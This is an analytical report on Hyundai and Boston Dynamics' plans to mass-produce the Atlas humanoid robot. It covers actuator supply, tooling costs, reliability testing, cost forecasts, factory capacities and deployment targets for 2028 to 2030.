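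Having two battery suppliers gives Boston Dynamics some protection if one has a fire or a shortage, provided both make packs that fit the same robot. Hyundai Mobis is the only actuator supplier, so a stoppage there would halt production of Atlas. But a single supplier can spread the cost of its machinery over more identical parts.

### Small numbers and volume production

Boston Dynamics announced on 5 January that it would begin making the production Atlas "immediately". On 30 October, Hyundai Mobis told investors that it would start making prototype actuators in November at its research centre in Uiwang, near Seoul. It expects to supply finished actuators in 2028 (함, 2026, *2028년 미국 공장에 투입되는 아틀라스... 현대모비스가 ‘움직임’ 책임진다*).

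The two statements are compatible because Boston Dynamics was describing small-scale production at its headquarters. At that scale, skilled technicians can assemble robots largely by hand from parts machined one at a time, and adjust any that don't fit.

Volume production needs dedicated tools and processes that can make thousands of parts without adjustment. Suppose, for illustration, that a workshop can machine a piece of the frame for $500, or a supplier can cast it for $50 after spending $200,000 on a mould. The mould pays for itself after about 444 parts. It would add $2,000 to the cost of each piece for 100 robots, but less than $7 for 30,000 robots. A mould also makes design changes expensive, so a company that expects to revise the hardware several times has good reason to delay buying moulds.

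A workshop that finishes one robot every working day makes about 250 a year. To make 30,000 a year, a factory running two eight-hour shifts a day, 250 days a year, has to finish one every eight minutes.

Hyundai Mobis was only about to start on prototypes, so the robots that Boston Dynamics built in 2026 almost certainly have actuators from its own workshop or outside suppliers. The results from RMAC will therefore be very useful for judging the robot's software and general layout, but less useful for predicting how long the actuators in the 2028 version will last.

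Hyundai Mobis and Boston Dynamics plan to test the new actuators together before supply begins. To be 95 per cent confident that an actuator fails on average no more than once in 50,000 hours, they would need about 150,000 actuator-hours of testing without a failure (50,000 × −ln 0.05). A set of 230 actuators, roughly enough for ten robots, would reach that total in only 27 days of continuous running.

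But such a test catches random faults, not wear. Boston Dynamics wants Atlas to run continuously for at least three years, or about 26,000 hours. An actuator that started running at the beginning of November 2026 would reach only 19,000 hours by the end of 2028. To measure wear sooner, the engineers will have to accelerate it with heavier loads or higher temperatures, then judge how well the results predict wear in normal use.

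Citing unnamed industry sources, 권 (2026) reported in *머리부터 관절까지···현대차그룹 아틀라스, 韓 부품사 시계 돈다* that Boston Dynamics had ordered parts for 10,000 robots. If the report is correct, the order is a strong sign that the company is serious about volume production, since 10,000 robots need around 230,000 main actuators. However, 권 notes that the suppliers still have to prepare their production lines and pass quality checks.

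### What a robot costs

The most widely available cost figures come from an article about an investor event that Hyundai held in Boston on 18 May 2026. The Asia Business Daily, which published it, puts the production cost at $140,000 a robot in the first phase of mass production, falling to $30,000 once production exceeds 50,000 robots. The article doesn't attribute either figure to a named speaker, so it is unclear whether Hyundai presented them or the newspaper got them elsewhere. Both are forecasts of manufacturing cost, and customers would normally pay more.

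"Exceeds 50,000" probably refers to robots in total rather than robots a year, because the planned factory can make only 30,000 a year. Hyundai intends to put about 25,000 Atlas robots in Hyundai and Kia plants, which is half of 50,000, so reaching the lower cost would take many outside customers or further orders from the group.

The fall in cost is steep but not impossible. In many industries, the cost of a product drops by a roughly constant percentage each time total output doubles, and early aircraft makers saw drops of around 20 per cent. If the thousandth Atlas costs $140,000 and the 50,000th costs $30,000, the cost has to fall by 24 per cent with each of the 5.6 doublings in between. At that rate, the 25,000th robot would still cost about $39,000. If the first phase lasts until the 10,000th robot, with the cost still at $140,000, the cost would then have to fall by almost half with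 each doubling, which is much harder to believe.

Boston Dynamics said in the documentary that it had cut the cost of some components by 60 to 80 per cent in moving from the prototype to the product, which suggests that large reductions are possible. However, going from $140,000 to $30,000 means cutting the cost of the whole robot by 79 per cent, and the $140,000 figure may already include some of the easy savings.

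The lower figure looks especially ambitious because of the cost of the actuators. The brokerage LS Securities estimates that each Atlas has 31 body actuators, at $800 to $1,100 each in mass production, according to Financial News. Together they would cost Boston Dynamics $24,800 to $34,100. At the lowest price, a $30,000 budget would have only $5,200 left for the hands, batteries, computer, cameras, frame and assembly.

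At $800 each, 23 actuators would cost $18,400, or about 61 per cent of $30,000, which is close to Hyundai Mobis's estimate of the actuators' share. The $30,000 forecast is therefore plausible if the lower count is right, or if actuators eventually cost less than LS Securities assumes.

For a factory, the cost per hour matters more than the cost of the robot. Spread over three years, $140,000 comes to $5.33 an hour if the robot works continuously and $23.33 if it works a single eight-hour shift 250 days a year. Neither figure includes the manufacturer's profit, repairs, spare batteries, connection to the factory's computers or the people who help when the robot gets stuck. Running the first robots around the clock could therefore improve their economics more than a modest price cut would.

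### Thirty thousand robots, 350,000 actuators

In August 2025, Hyundai announced a plan for an American factory with a capacity of 30,000 robots a year. A Hyundai official told Lee on 22 September 2026 that the group was still planning it. The Korea Daily wrote on 1 October that the group had already built the factory, which is wrong, or at least very premature.

Hyundai Mobis is to run a separate American factory with a capacity of 350,000 actuators a year, starting in 2028. That doesn't match the robot factory's capacity if all the robots are Atlases.

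| Actuators in each Atlas | Robots that 350,000 actuators would equip | Actuators that 30,000 robots would need |
|---|---|---|
| About 10, according to The Asia Business Daily | 35,000 | 300,000 |
| 23, from Chris Thorne's count of main actuators | About 15,200 | 690,000 |
| 31, according to LS Securities | About 11,300 | 930,000 |

The count of about ten actuators can't be right for the whole robot, since two legs alone need about twelve. The newspaper may have divided 350,000 by 30,000, which gives 11.7. Or the count could cover only one type of actuator, since Thorne counted ten of one type and 13 of the other. In that case, Hyundai Mobis would have to make the second type somewhere else.

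LS Securities describes the 31 as body actuators, which supports the view that this count excludes the hands. Adding two hands with 13 actuators each would bring the total for 30,000 robots a year to about 1.7 million actuators.

The robot factory is also supposed to be able to make several kinds of robot, but even 30,000 Spots and no Atlases would need 360,000 actuators, still more than 350,000, because each Spot has 12 joints in its legs. More likely, 350,000 is only the actuator factory's initial capacity, or Hyundai Mobis will make some of the parts in South Korea.

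The gap need not delay Hyundai's own deployment much. An output of 350,000 actuators a year would equip the 25,000 robots for its plants in about 20 months at 23 actuators per robot, or a little over two years at 31. These times assume full output from the first day, which new factories rarely achieve. Hyundai wants to deploy the robots "over the next few years", so a shortage of actuators would limit sales to other companies before it limited the group's own plans.

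Hyundai Mobis expects to begin supplying the actuators in 2028, while LS Securities thought the company could start earning money from robot parts in 2027. The company's date is newer and more reliable, although it could receive some payment for prototypes or development earlier.

### Sequencing in 2028, assembly in 2030

권 (2026) reports in *공급망 구축부터 고난도 작업까지···2030 아틀라스 청사진 나왔다* that Hyundai wants the core parts ready for volume production in 2027. The deployment dates depend on the parts being ready then.

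| Target date | Planned step |
|---|---|
| 2028 | Part sequencing at the Metaplant |
| Second half of 2029 | First robots at Kia's plant in Georgia |
| 2030 | Parts assembly |

The 2028 target is plausible for a limited number of robots. The electric prototype sorted roof racks in the October 2025 test, and the developers get about two years of practice on the same kind of work at RMAC. But the actuator factory is also due to open in 2028, and Hyundai Mobis is due to begin supply that year. If either is late, Boston Dynamics could still equip one plant with robots from its workshop, at a higher cost.

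Hyundai also has to reach an understanding with its workers. According to IT之家, Kia's union has called for a body to protect workers' rights as AI spreads. Jang Jaehoon, Hyundai's vice chairman, has responded to fears of job losses by saying that people will still have to run, train and maintain the robots. Such disputes could slow the spread of Atlas to plants with strong unions, even if the robot works well.

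Assembly by 2030 is a much harder target than sequencing, in which the shelf and the dolly stand still while Atlas works. On an assembly line that builds 60 cars an hour, with 6 m from the front of one car to the front of the next, the cars move at 10 cm per second. The network that controlled the electric prototype normally carried out 0.8 seconds of movement before it predicted again from new images. The car would move 8 cm in that time, far too much for lining up a bolt with a hole. The software would have to predict the car's motion accurately or correct the hand much more often, and the robot would have to work with people close by.
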